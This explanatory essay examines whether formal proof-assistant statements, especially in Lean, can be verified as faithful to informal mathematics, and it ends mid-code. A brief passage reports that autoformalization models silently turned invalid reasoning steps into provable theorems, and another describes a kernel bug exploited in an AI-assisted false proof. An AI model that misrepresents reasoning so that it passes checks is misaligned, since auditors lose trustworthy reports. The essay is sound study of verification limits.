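# Whether the step from an informal claim to a formal statement can be verified

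## What a proof checker checks, and what it leaves to the reader

Formalization means rewriting mathematics in a language exact enough for a computer to check. A mathematician starts with an informal claim, made in ordinary language that colleagues understand through shared conventions, and translates it into a formal statement. The rules and definitions of the formal language fix the statement's meaning exactly. A proof checker can then confirm that every step in a proof of the formal statement follows. It cannot confirm in the same way that the formal statement means what the informal claim meant. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything can, and the question matters in practice now that AI systems write formal statements and proofs in large numbers.

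Mathematicians call such a program a proof assistant. They most often use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013; others include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) traces Lean's appeal to a "trust bottleneck". Nobody can personally check every result that new work builds on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A formal proof lets them build on a result wherever it appeared. Lean's users also share Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that anyone can reuse. At a 2025 workshop that the foundation hosted for 57 early-career researchers, participants completed a formalization of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Later projects now use the pieces they wrote.

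Alex Kontorovich, one of the workshop's leaders, points out that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35 as readily as a deep theorem, so people still have to judge which results are interesting. They also have to judge what a certified theorem means, and this need is easier to forget.

### From a sentence to a checked theorem

Take the sentence "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", which students of analysis learn as the extreme value theorem. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. In Lean the claim can look like this:

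```
theorem attains_max {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (compact : IsCompact K) (nonempty : K.Nonempty)
    (continuous : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

The top line introduces a set K of real numbers and a function f. Three hypotheses follow: K is compact, K is nonempty, and f is continuous on K. The conclusion is that there is (∃) a point x in K such that for all (∀) y in K, f(y) is at most f(x). The word "sorry" is a placeholder for the missing proof. `IsCompact` and `ContinuousOn` are defined in Mathlib, so the meaning of the statement depends on those definitions.

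To finish the theorem, a user replaces "sorry" with a proof, usually written with tactics, which are commands that build pieces of a proof automatically. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, explains that every tactic produces a proof in a small core language, and that a minimal program called the kernel does nothing except check such proofs. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but its faults alone cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

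Lean's kernel checks whether the proof is valid, that is, whether the formal statement follows from accepted axioms. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Three standard ones are harmless, and a "sorry" anywhere in the chain of earlier results appears in the list as an extra axiom.

The theorem that the kernel accepted may not be the formal statement its author announced, because Lean lets users redefine notation and even the natural numbers. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that a user can therefore prove a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but states something else. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, addresses this with a tool named comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with "sorry" for its proof. Someone else, who need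 not be trusted, submits a file with the proof filled in. Comparator checks that the two statements match, including every definition they depend on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

The remaining question is whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it says what the informal claim meant on at least one reading, or precise sense, that competent people would accept. Computers can check validity and whether statements match, but the manual offers no tool for checking faithfulness. Even after the strictest run of comparator, users must still assume that nobody made an error in writing the challenge file. Anybody can write a complicated formula, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, but the name doesn't ensure that the formula expresses the famous hypothesis about prime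 numbers. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's own statement of that hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the Lean community's checklist requires an expert's confirmation as part of verification.

### One theorem in three versions

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, set three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem side by side. One is the faithful version shown above. Another drops the hypothesis that K is nonempty. The remaining one keeps every hypothesis and swaps the quantifiers in the conclusion, so that it reads:

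```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

All three are well-formed, and Lean raises no objection to any of them as a statement.

The version without "nonempty" is false. The empty set is compact, since it is trivially closed and bounded, and every function on it is continuous, but it has no point where a maximum could occur. Nobody can prove this version, and someone who tries has a fair chance of noticing why.

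The swapped version is harder to catch because it is true. The faithful version says that there is a single x with f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y, while the swapped version allows a different x for each y, so x = y always works. The proof takes one line and uses neither compactness nor continuity. The conclusion holds even for f(x) = x on the whole real line, which has no maximum. The kernel still accepts the theorem, and comparator would too if the swapped line were in the challenge file.

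Both defective versions are misformalizations, meaning formal statements that are well formed but not faithful. One of them is also provable. Mohammad and Sheikh note that a program that proves the faithful version and a program that proves the swapped one report the same success, so automated tests of faithfulness, including theirs, need some other signal.

The English sentence also lacks the word "nonempty". The textbook *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* states the theorem for a function on "a compact set", directly after a theorem whose hypotheses do include "nonempty". In Mathlib, the English comment above the version for minima also mentions only a compact set, but the formal statement beneath it requires a nonempty one. Few mathematicians would call the textbook's theorem false for this reason, because they supply the missing word without noticing. A word-for-word translation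 is therefore unfaithful here, and the faithful translation contains a hypothesis that appears nowhere in the original. A reader who doesn't know the convention can't determine whether the translation is faithful just by comparing the two texts.

The informal claim can also be formalized in more than one way. Mathlib's version covers functions from any topological space into a wide class of ordered spaces, with the version for real numbers as a special case. *Analysis I, Section 9.6*, a Lean companion to another textbook, covers only closed and bounded intervals and generally follows the book where doing so conflicts with idiomatic Lean.

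### How a library's conventions change what a statement means

In the swapped version, the flaw is at least visible in the statement. Other flaws are in the definitions the statement uses. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so x/0 needs a value, and the library sets it to 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 for the same reason. The *Natural numbers* page of Lean's documentation gives 5 − 10 = 0 as a theorem and shows that the same expression equals −5 for integers. Mathlib's documentation calls the 0 a "garbage value".

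Lean's conventions for division and subtraction can make a familiar statement false. "If a/b = 0, then a = 0" is true in ordinary algebra, where b is assumed not to be 0. In Lean, the statement is false unless that condition is written out, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. "If a − b = 0, then a = b" is true for integers but false for Lean's natural numbers, where 5 − 10 = 0.

Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, raised this worry with Lean users after finishing an introductory book. On seeing a/b = 0, Boldt concludes that a is 0 without considering that b might be 0. The experienced users who replied conceded the risk but defended Lean's convention that a/0 = 0. Jireh Loreaux suggested writing 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with a stricter division operator, which requires a proof that each denominator is nonzero before the expression makes sense. Bhavik Mehta added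 that the convention does not let incorrect proofs through. The classic trick proofs of 1 = 0 fail in Lean because the division theorem they need requires a nonzero divisor. Mehta acknowledged, however, that the convention can make a reasonable-looking statement mean something other than it should.

The Riemann zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics. In Mathlib its value there is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. This value is an accident of how the definition of the function interacts with the convention that 1/0 = 0. In the thread, James Hanson pointed out that if the value had been 0, some innocent-looking formal versions of the Riemann hypothesis would have been trivially false, because 1 would have counted as a zero. Mathlib's developers had to prove that the value is not 0. They also included the condition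 s ≠ 1 in the library's statement of the hypothesis, though it isn't strictly needed. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, a collection of formally verified oddities, also includes the value at 1, but it describes the convention behind it as apparently the best practice for division.

Mathlib assigns the integral 0 to any function that has no integral, which can make a formal statement hard to interpret. Boldt could not translate one formal change-of-variables rule back into mathematics because it had no hypothesis on the integrand g. Perhaps one side was 0 because the integral did not exist, while the other side happened to be 0. Sébastien Gouëzel agreed that the rule alone does not exclude this. The preceding theorem in Mathlib rules it out by showing that one side is integrable exactly when the other is. A careful reader of a formal statement may therefore also have to read its definitions and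 the theorems around it.

### Translating a statement and translating an argument

Autoformalization is the use of an AI system to translate informal mathematics into a formal language. Translating a statement produces a formal statement with "sorry" in place of a proof, while translating an argument is a separate task that produces the proof, including all its intermediate claims.

Someone who only wants to know that a theorem is true doesn't need the formal proof to follow the author's reasoning, because a different proof establishes the theorem equally well. Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Theorems*, Lean also determines the statement completely before it processes the proof, so that editing the proof cannot accidentally change the statement. With Lean, researchers can trust AI-generated proofs of lemmas without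 worrying about hallucinations, as the Simons Foundation's article says, but this assurance does not cover the lemmas' statements if an AI wrote those too.

Most of the labour used to go into the proof. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook recalls a rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours. Assuming a research article takes twenty times as much work per page, Cook estimates that formalizing a 166-page OpenAI paper would take 132,800 person-hours. OpenAI verified its proof in Lean in 17 hours, saving labour on the part of the work that a kernel can check.

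When the purpose is to find out whether a particular argument is sound, as when a referee doubts a step or a developer audits a language model's written reasoning, each step needs a faithful translation, including any mistakes. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to fail. A system may turn a valid step into a false formal statement (error induction), turn an invalid step into a true one (silent correction), or preserve truth or falsity but lose the meaning (semantic drift). An example of semantic drift is translating every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1.

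In one example from Cornish and colleagues, x is a real number with 3^x = 5. The researchers made a step invalid by changing a 45 to a 51. Kimina, a model trained for autoformalization, had correctly made x real when translating the original step, but it made x a natural number when translating the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the invalid step became a provable theorem. Of the eight systems tested, all four that were trained specifically for autoformalization frequently corrected errors silently. Among those four, the better a system was at formalizing correct reasoning, the more often it silently corrected errors. An auditor who relied on these systems would therefore see invalid arguments pass the proof checker. General-purpose models silently corrected errors much less often.

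### When the checker itself fails

All of this assumes that the kernel works correctly. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is the nearly century-old claim that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1 always leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no "sorry" and the kernel accepted it.

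The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces long passages of de Moura's account. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types that refer to themselves through some other type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary type for each such definition. If the definition had a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the term the user had supplied for it. A nonsensical term there was enough to derive False, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which every theorem follows. Ordinary users would not have run into the bug, because Lean's front end catches the bad term; an exploit had to send the definition directly to the kernel. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False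 and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. De Moura classes the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

Independent checking helped less than one might have hoped. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the exploit worked even against comparator. Nanoda, Chris Bailey's separate Rust kernel, did not share the official kernel's bug. But a version of nanoda only a week out of date had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's file got past both kernels. Another checker, lean4lean, did share the official kernel's bug because its handling of these types was ported from the official code. De Moura still concludes that a second kernel works, provided that people keep both kernels up to date, because the exploit needed two distinct bugs.

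Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges. Lean has had more since, including a flaw in how the kernel stored the results of equality checks. The Lean Language Reference records the fix, which came after Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the flaw using the company's internal models. People who reviewed the Collatz file could see that it contained a cheat, but one party to the wager in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI review.

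A kernel bug is an error in the proof checker, whereas a misformalization is an error in the statement being proved. A kernel that accepts a proof of False will accept any theorem, so no care in wording the Collatz conjecture could have prevented the false disproof. The proof of the swapped extreme value theorem is correct, so every sound kernel will accept it, and checking it with more kernels won't reveal the error. A proof of False is also obviously wrong, so Gopinathan could report one to the developers and expect them to act. The swapped theorem contradicts nothing, so it can stay in a library for years until somebody who knows what the extreme value theorem is for reads it closely.

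## The case that faithfulness can never be formally proved

Whoever notices the swapped extreme value theorem will do so by comparing the formal statement with what mathematicians mean by the theorem, which lies outside Lean. Many logicians and programmers have held that no proof could make that comparison. Some argue from the nature of informal claims. Others point to what happens when somebody tries to avoid the difficulty by first writing the claim out formally.

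### The category argument

A formal proof is a list of sentences in a formal language, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. An informal claim is not a sentence in such a language, so the rules do not apply to it. It seems to follow that no formal proof can show that a formal statement means the same as an informal claim.

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 81 papers on translating ordinary language into formal languages. It argues that fully formal verification that a translation is equivalent to the original appears impossible even in principle, because natural language and its intended meaning are inherently informal. The logician J. Barkley Rosser had made the same point in a question that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) placed at the head of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems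 and Programs*. He asked how someone who offers a precise definition of logical correctness, meant to match his vague intuitive feeling for it, intends to show that the two are the same.

The argument's premises are hard to deny, but they aren't enough to establish its conclusion, because people regularly use formal theories to prove things about objects that aren't sentences. An engineer can prove that a bridge of certain dimensions will bear a certain load, because the theory has terms that stand for the bridge. A theory could also have terms that stand for an English sentence. Lean can store the text of the extreme value theorem as a string of characters, and since Richard Montague's work around 1970 linguists have written formal rules that assign meanings to fragments of English. If such rules were written in Lean, somebody could prove that they assign to this string exactly the proposition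 that the faithful version states.

That proof would be only as reliable as the rules. If the rules allowed "a compact set" to be empty, they would produce the false version of the theorem, and Lean would confirm that they did. The proof would leave open the question it was meant to answer, which is whether the rules interpret English correctly, including its unspoken conventions. The category argument should therefore conclude, more carefully, that a formal proof can deal with an informal claim only through a formal stand-in, and that someone has to judge whether the stand-in is faithful.

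Even with a good stand-in, it isn't obvious what the proof should prove. Logical equivalence is too weak. Any two theorems are equivalent, since each follows from the axioms whether or not one assumes the other. The faithful extreme value theorem and the swapped one are both theorems, so Lean can prove that one holds if and only if the other does. One of Lean's three standard axioms even makes equivalent propositions equal, so Lean can prove that the extreme value theorem and 2 + 2 = 4 are the same proposition. Auerbach (2007) gave a smaller example in *Formalization Thesis*, a thread on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. The obvious formal version of "the even prime plus 2 equals 4" doesn't mean the same thing as 2 + 2 = 4, although the even prime is 2. An equivalence proof is more informative when nobody has proved or disproved either statement, but it still shows only that they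 are both true or both false.

### The regress argument

Someone could write a specification, which states formally what the informal claim requires, and prove that the formal statement meets it. This wouldn't prove the statement faithful, because the specification is also a formal statement and may itself be unfaithful. Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, described this problem for computer programs in a letter that Communications of the ACM printed with several others as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Before a computer can check a program against its specification, somebody must encode the specification, and people make mistakes in encodings just as they do in programs. Turner concluded that the check could show only that one encoding does the same thing as another, not that either does what the people who ordered the system had in mind.

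Spelled out for mathematics, the argument has these premises:

1. Somebody knows that a formal statement is faithful only if they have a formal proof that it is.
2. Such a proof has to compare the formal statement with a formal specification of the informal claim.
3. The proof gives knowledge of faithfulness only if somebody already knows that the specification is faithful.

Formally proving that a specification is faithful to an informal claim requires a second specification that states the claim formally. The second must also be proved faithful, which requires a third, and so on without end. Nobody has completed an infinite series of proofs, so on this argument nobody knows that any formal statement is faithful.

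This conclusion is much stronger than the category argument's, and everything in it beyond "no formal proof" comes from premise 1. Without that premise, the others imply only that every chain of formal comparisons ends in a specification that people accept for some other reason, which might be a good one.

One could derive premise 1 from a general rule that formal proof is the only source of knowledge, but nobody has a formal proof of that rule, or of the axioms from which formal proofs start. The premise also rules out cases that nobody seriously doubts. People who know elementary arithmetic know that the formula 2 + 2 = 4 means that two and two make four. Anybody who denied that this is knowledge would have trouble learning anything from a proof checker, because they would have to understand its output too. Lewis Carroll made a related point in 1895 with a tortoise who accepts the premises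 of an argument but keeps asking for a further premise that the conclusion follows from the ones so far. Achilles writes each one down and never reaches the conclusion. At some point one has to draw an inference instead of adding a premise, and likewise one has to understand some formal statement without translating it into another.

The regress shows that knowledge of faithfulness has to come from something other than formal proof, not that such knowledge is impossible. In practice, a further specification is worth writing if people can judge it more easily than the statement it replaces. "The output is in order and contains the same items as the input" is easier to judge than a thousand lines of sorting code. Little is gained if the specification is about as long as the program, as Turner assumed it would be. The situation is usually better in mathematics, because a theorem takes a few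 lines to state even when its proof takes hundreds of pages.

A short statement may still hide a mistake in its definitions. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. No number satisfied the attempt's definition of "prime", so the theorem applied to nothing. In a proof assistant, the chain of definitions behind a statement is finite, so checking it can be tedious but doesn't lead to another infinite regress.

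Harvey Abramson raised a different regress in a letter in Communications of the ACM. If a program that verifies programs should itself be verified, Abramson asked, what verifies the verifier's verifier? Like the bugs in Lean's kernel, this regress concerns the checker, and resolving it would not solve Turner's problem.

### Chow's Formalization Thesis

Timothy Chow (2007) started the mailing-list thread Auerbach was writing in. Chow wanted a name for something mathematicians take for granted, and proposed the Formalization Thesis: for every theorem mathematicians prove in the ordinary way, some formal theorem of ZFC, the usual system of axioms for set theory, expresses it faithfully. He was willing to replace ZFC with a somewhat weaker or stronger system, and meant to include definitions and conjectures as well as theorems. The name recalls the Church-Turing thesis, which also equates an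 informal notion with a formal one.

People rely on the thesis more often than they notice. For example, many regard Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as the end of David Hilbert's program of proving mathematics consistent by elementary means. But the theorem is about a formal sentence, written Con(PA), and as Chow pointed out, this view requires assuming that Con(PA) adequately expresses the consistency of arithmetic. The big projects in computer-checked proof rely on the same kind of assumption, including Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's formalization of the Kepler conjecture on how densely one can pack spheres.

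Most of the objections were to the word "faithfully". William Tait (2007) objected that translating mathematics into set theory adds structure that isn't part of the meaning. For instance, set theorists usually define the ordered pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, but nobody plotting a point on a graph is thinking of that set. Catarina Dutilh (2007) replied that formalizing is a kind of translation, and that philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted whether translations can be objectively accurate. A theorem would probably also have several faithful translations. Vaughan Pratt (2007) argued that the thesis needed an account of what it means to express something faithfully, and that Chow's examples only raised this question again in particular cases.

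Dutilh then proposed splitting the thesis in two. The Expressibility Thesis is that the formal language can faithfully express every theorem of ordinary mathematics. The Provability Thesis is that, if so, the formal versions are provable from the axioms. Provability is a formal issue, but Dutilh considers expressibility a conceptual one, which people would have to settle theorem by theorem, and they would probably disagree about some of the translations.

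Chow took this as a prediction and thought it would fail. If Dutilh were right, a critic could wait for Hales to finish Flyspeck and then announce that the computer had verified something other than the Kepler conjecture. Nobody seemed to have raised a substantive objection like that to any formalization, although Chow admitted that the field was young and few people had looked closely. Mathematicians do differ over what certain theorems say. Two of them, asked separately to state the fundamental theorem of calculus, might use different kinds of integral or allow different functions. But Chow expected them to then agree that there were two theorems, each with its own formal version.

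Chow's observation is good evidence that competent people come to agree when they compare a translation with its original, but weaker evidence that translations are right. The formalizers of 2007 were mostly experts who spent years on a single theorem, and a mistake causes no disagreement if nobody notices it. This happened with the Isabelle version of quadratic reciprocity, which used a definition of "prime" under which there are no primes. Nobody who saw that consequence would defend the definition.

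Joe Shipman (2007) defended a version of the thesis that allows a translation to add structure so long as it loses nothing essential, and challenged the critics to name a mathematical statement that set theory cannot adequately represent. Andrej Bauer (2008) offered examples from non-classical mathematics. Vladimir Sazonov (2008) argued that every mathematical statement can be formalized in some system, because by present standards people call a text mathematical only once they are convinced it can be formalized. Andre Rodin (2008) complained that without a rigorous definition of faithfulness the thesis has no definite truth value, and that anybody can make it true by weakening the requirement enough. Rodin also warned that an unrigorous translation may produce a rigorous formal theory.

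Chow had meanwhile lowered the requirement. Chow's "Mizar version" of the thesis, named after the proof assistant, is that Mizar can check any claim to have proved a theorem of ordinary mathematics. If a theorem needs an extra axiom A, Mizar can check "if A, then the theorem". The translation need not preserve every shade of meaning, as long as people accept the computer's verdict as a verdict on the original proof. Dutilh answered that whether they should accept it is again for mathematicians to debate, and that no algorithm can decide it. Chow immediately conceded that this was obviously true, and said it was why the proposal had been called a thesis.

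By then Chow and Dutilh agreed that no formal method establishes faithfulness and that people often recognize it anyway. Chow used Tait's example to explain how. Mathematicians accept {{x}, {x, y}} as an ordered pair because they can prove that two such sets are equal exactly when their first entries match and their second entries match, which is all that anyone wants from a pair. Dutilh agreed that what a statement expresses and what one can prove about it are intertwined. Formal proof can therefore help people judge faithfulness by establishing that a definition has the properties they expect, but people have to supply those expectations.

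### The 2010 version and its converse

Chow returned to the list in May 2010 with a version that avoids the word "faithfully". In this version, for any precise mathematical statement, one can exhibit a formal sentence S such that any acceptable proof of the statement can serve as a model for a formal proof of S from ZFC. Sazonov called this a tautology, and Marc Alcobé (2010) thought it looked more like a definition of "precise mathematical statement" than a claim one could justify.

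Daniel Méhkeri (2010) accepted the thesis but rejected its converse, that every formal proof of S corresponds to an acceptable proof of the original statement. Méhkeri argued that if both were true, a single formal system would contain exactly the acceptable proofs, and that Chow's willingness to replace ZFC with a slightly weaker or stronger system amounted to admitting that no such system exists. Gyorgy Sereny (2010) rejected the converse because some formal proofs are too long or complex for any human to grasp, and it makes no sense to call those acceptable. Chow told Méhkeri that the objection did not undermine the thesis, because the thesis was meant to help explain to non-specialists why Gödel's theorem matters to Hilbert's program.

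It does matter to anyone who has a computer-checked proof of S and wants to conclude that the informal claim is true, because that requires the converse of Chow's thesis. The swapped extreme value theorem shows how little the thesis itself excludes. Any acceptable proof of the real theorem can be formalized and extended with the final step that if one x works for every y, then for every y there is an x that works. The result is a formal proof of the swapped version, which therefore meets Chow's 2010 condition.

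The converse would exclude the swapped version, since no mathematician would accept its one-line proof as a proof of the extreme value theorem. But one has to know what the extreme value theorem says to see that the proof is unacceptable. Restating the thesis in terms of proofs therefore still relies on the judgment that the troublesome word stood for. Méhkeri's own doubt about the converse is easier to deal with, because it is about which axioms people accept, and Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on.

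### The same dispute about software

Programmers had much of this debate a generation earlier. Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. De Millo and colleagues attacked it in 1979, mainly on the ground that nobody would ever read the proofs. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining it to each other, reworking it and using it, and no one would do that with a 20,000-line verification. They also raised what they called a fundamental logical objection. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the transition between them "must necessarily be informal". They thought this was self-evident and were dismayed to learn that it was controversial. They added that, as opponents of formalism, they would not reject verification for this reason alone, but they wondered how people who wanted everything to be formal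 could accept an informal step.

One defender of verification agreed, in a letter to Communications of the ACM, that there is no way of proving what users want, even though one can prove that a program meets its specification. A verified program might still send somebody a check for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. Showing that software is correct therefore takes a formal step and an informal one, and neither is valid without the other. According to the letter, most people in the field had long thought of verification as purely formal, but that view had been obsolete for at least two years. In his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Leslie Lamport asked only that programmers convince their readers as mathematicians do. He later complained that De Millo and colleagues had contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with an unrealistic idea of verification that only its most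 naive proponents held, though he acknowledged that there were quite a few of them.

Richard Hill, who wrote statistical software, sided with De Millo and colleagues, but Hill's experience is evidence against the skeptical version of the regress. Hill wrote that errors in a specification are the expensive ones, and that neither tests nor proofs can reveal them because the program meets the specification. Yet users find them very quickly. Hill cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations in which enhancements for users took 40 percent of maintenance time, against 17 percent for emergency fixes and routine debugging. People evidently can discover that a specification doesn't match what they meant, even if they do so late and at some expense.

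Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) illustrates the argument with a false alarm. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system. Smith argued that a program works with a model of the world. A proof of correctness relates the program to a specification written in terms of that model, but no comparable theory covers the relation between the model and the world. A proof that the Greenland system met its specification would therefore not have revealed that the moon was missing from the model.

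James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) is often mentioned alongside Smith's argument, but it concerns the step from a program to the physical machine that runs it. Fetzer argued that proofs can establish facts about an abstract algorithm but not about a machine running a program, because the machine's behavior depends on causes that only observation can establish. Ten computer scientists replied in a furious letter that Fetzer had refuted a claim that people in the field did not make. In 1989, the logician Jon Barwise treated the dispute as a familiar difficulty of applied mathematics, in which people prove theorems about a model and have to ask separately whether the model fits. For a Lean proof, Fetzer's worry is that the computer running the kernel may malfunction. Running the check again on another computer largely addresses this worry, but it doesn't address Smith's.

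Smith's worry is also less serious for most mathematics than for a radar station. A model of the sky has to leave things out, whereas a formal statement about prime numbers need not leave out anything that matters. The mathematical requirements also don't keep changing. De Millo and colleagues observed that the specifications of algorithms are concise and can stay the same for centuries, while those of commercial systems are enormous and may change by the hour. They mention the payroll of the French national railroad, which involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Both cases require a step from informal to formal, but a person is far more likely to get it right for Euclid's algorithm than for the railroad's payroll.

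### What equivalence means, and how people check it

These debates are difficult partly because "verify" can refer to a standard or to a procedure. Mensfelt and colleagues separate the two. Their semantic equivalence criterion, E, defines when a formal expression means the same as an informal one. Their validation criterion, V, is a practical test of whether a given pair meets E, and it is usually an approximation. They define formalization relative to E because formal languages rarely capture everything in the original, and people choose which aspects to preserve according to the task. Chow had come to a similar view, that "faithfully" means good enough for some purpose.

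Some of their cases show how far apart E and V can be. In one, a language model translated an Olympiad problem into Isabelle. The problem was to prove that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. E required the translation to keep every important mathematical detail. One V scored how closely the translation's wording matched a version by human experts, and a wrong translation can pass that test if it differs by only one symbol. The other V had a person read selected translations, which is reliable but slow.

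In another case, a system translated the premises "all squares have four sides" and "all four-sided things are shapes" into logic, and an automatic prover derived that all squares are shapes. Here V checked whether the final answer matched the known one. A translation that replaced both premises with "all squares are shapes" would also pass.

The best check was for simple two-player games. In one game, one partner prefers the opera and the other prefers football, but both would rather be together than apart, and the text gives each of them a payoff for every outcome. The researchers translated the description into a logic program, queried every combination of choices, and compared the payoffs with the correct ones. Since there are only four combinations, this V settles everything that E asked about the payoffs. But the correct payoffs came from somebody who had read and understood the description.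 That person took the informal step in preparing the answers, and the computer then compared one formal object with another, as Turner said it would. The check is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that nobody can verify faithfulness mechanically.

Given this distinction, the category argument still holds, but less follows from it. No V formally proves that the informal claim and the formal statement meet E, but a V may still be very reliable, and we can ask how often it is wrong. Some philosophers have tried to make E itself exact. In *Adequate formalization*, Baumgartner and Lampert (2007) propose a necessary and sufficient criterion for when a logical formula adequately formalizes a sentence. They conclude from it that logic cannot judge whether an informal argument is valid, and that logic is useful for showing the structure of informal reasoning.

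### Statements and proofs

A related dispute is about whether informal proofs owe their authority to formal ones. On what philosophers call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if it indicates a formal derivation that somebody could in principle write out. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Epistemic Value of Proof*, write that supporters of this view see informal proofs as sketches or abbreviations of formal ones. Critics reply that proofs convey ideas and understanding that no such derivation contains.

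DeDeo and Duede hold that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one only if it adequately represents the theorem and also tracks the steps of the argument. They illustrate tracking with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. It assumes that N is the largest prime, multiplies all the numbers up to N, and adds 1. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so the proof concludes that the result is prime, which is a contradiction. But the result need not be prime, since for N = 5 it is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean can prove a faithful statement of the theorem, but that doesn't make this proof valid.

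Only representation bears on whether a statement is faithful. Whether or not readers accept the Standard View, they need to know whether a theorem in Lean states what its name suggests, and they can be misled by the swapped extreme value theorem. Chow and Dutilh agreed that faithfulness is much harder to understand for proofs than for statements. Formalizers make proofs easier to compare by breaking them into small pieces, each with its own statement. DeDeo and Duede counted 17 labeled results in the informal proof of a theorem still known as the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa conjecture, and at least 910 separately declared definitions and results in the Lean version. Much of the question of whether the proof is faithful thus becomes whether each of several hundred statements is faithful.

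## The case that rigorous argument can pin down an informal notion

Mathematicians wrote rigorous proofs for two thousand years before anybody designed a formal language for them. Even if no formal proof can show that a formal statement matches an informal claim, an ordinary rigorous argument might. The logician Georg Kreisel defended this possibility in "Informal rigour and completeness proofs" (1967). He described formal rigour as setting out rules and checking that a derivation follows them. This doesn't help anyone choose the rules or the definitions. For that he recommended informal rigour, which means analysing an intuitive notion as precisely as one can, discarding its doubtful properties, and using the evident ones to settle every question they can. Kreisel never defined the method, as Dean and Kurokawa (2021) point out in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, but he likened it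 to "philosophical proof" and gave examples, the best known of which is about logical validity.

### Kreisel's argument about validity

The sentence "if one key opens every door, then every door has a key that opens it" is logically valid, because it stays true whatever "key", "door" and "opens" mean. (The same inference leads from the faithful extreme value theorem to the swapped one.) The converse is not valid. In a hotel without a master key, every door has a key that opens it, but no key opens every door. The hotel is a counterexample to the converse, meaning a structure in which it is false.

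Kreisel considered sentences of first-order logic, which can generalize about all objects but not about all sets of objects. He compared three properties that such a sentence can have:

- It is derivable if it has a proof in a fixed system of formal rules.
- It is intuitively valid if it is true in every structure whatsoever.
- It is set-theoretically valid if it is true in every structure whose objects form a set.

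Intuitive and set-theoretic validity sound alike, but they could in principle differ. The collection of all sets is too big to be a set, so a sentence might be true in every structure built on a set and yet false of the universe of sets as a whole. Kreisel ruled this out in three steps:

1. Every derivable sentence is intuitively valid.
2. Every intuitively valid sentence is set-theoretically valid.
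3. Every set-theoretically valid sentence is derivable.

Any set-theoretically valid sentence is derivable (step 3) and so intuitively valid (step 1). Together with step 2, this means that all three properties belong to exactly the same sentences. Hartry Field later named this a squeezing argument, because the informal notion lies between two formal ones that turn out to coincide.

Only step 3 is a mathematical theorem, the completeness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. Steps 1 and 2 are about intuitive validity, so people have to accept them by thinking about that notion. Kreisel supported step 1 by observing that logicians recognized Gottlob Frege's rules as valid before they had a set-theoretic definition of consequence in mind. Step 1 also follows from the claims that each axiom is valid and that each rule preserves validity. Step 2 is hard to reject, since structures built on sets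 are among the structures that intuitive validity covers. Gödel's proof also allows a weaker premise in place of step 2. Every sentence that isn't derivable has a counterexample whose objects are the natural numbers, so it is enough to accept that an intuitively valid sentence has no such counterexample. Accepting this requires no opinion about how large a structure can be.

Lean can check the final inference without a definition of intuitive validity, which appears here as `Val`:

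```
theorem squeeze {Sentence : Type}
    {Derivable Val NoCounterexample : Sentence → Prop}
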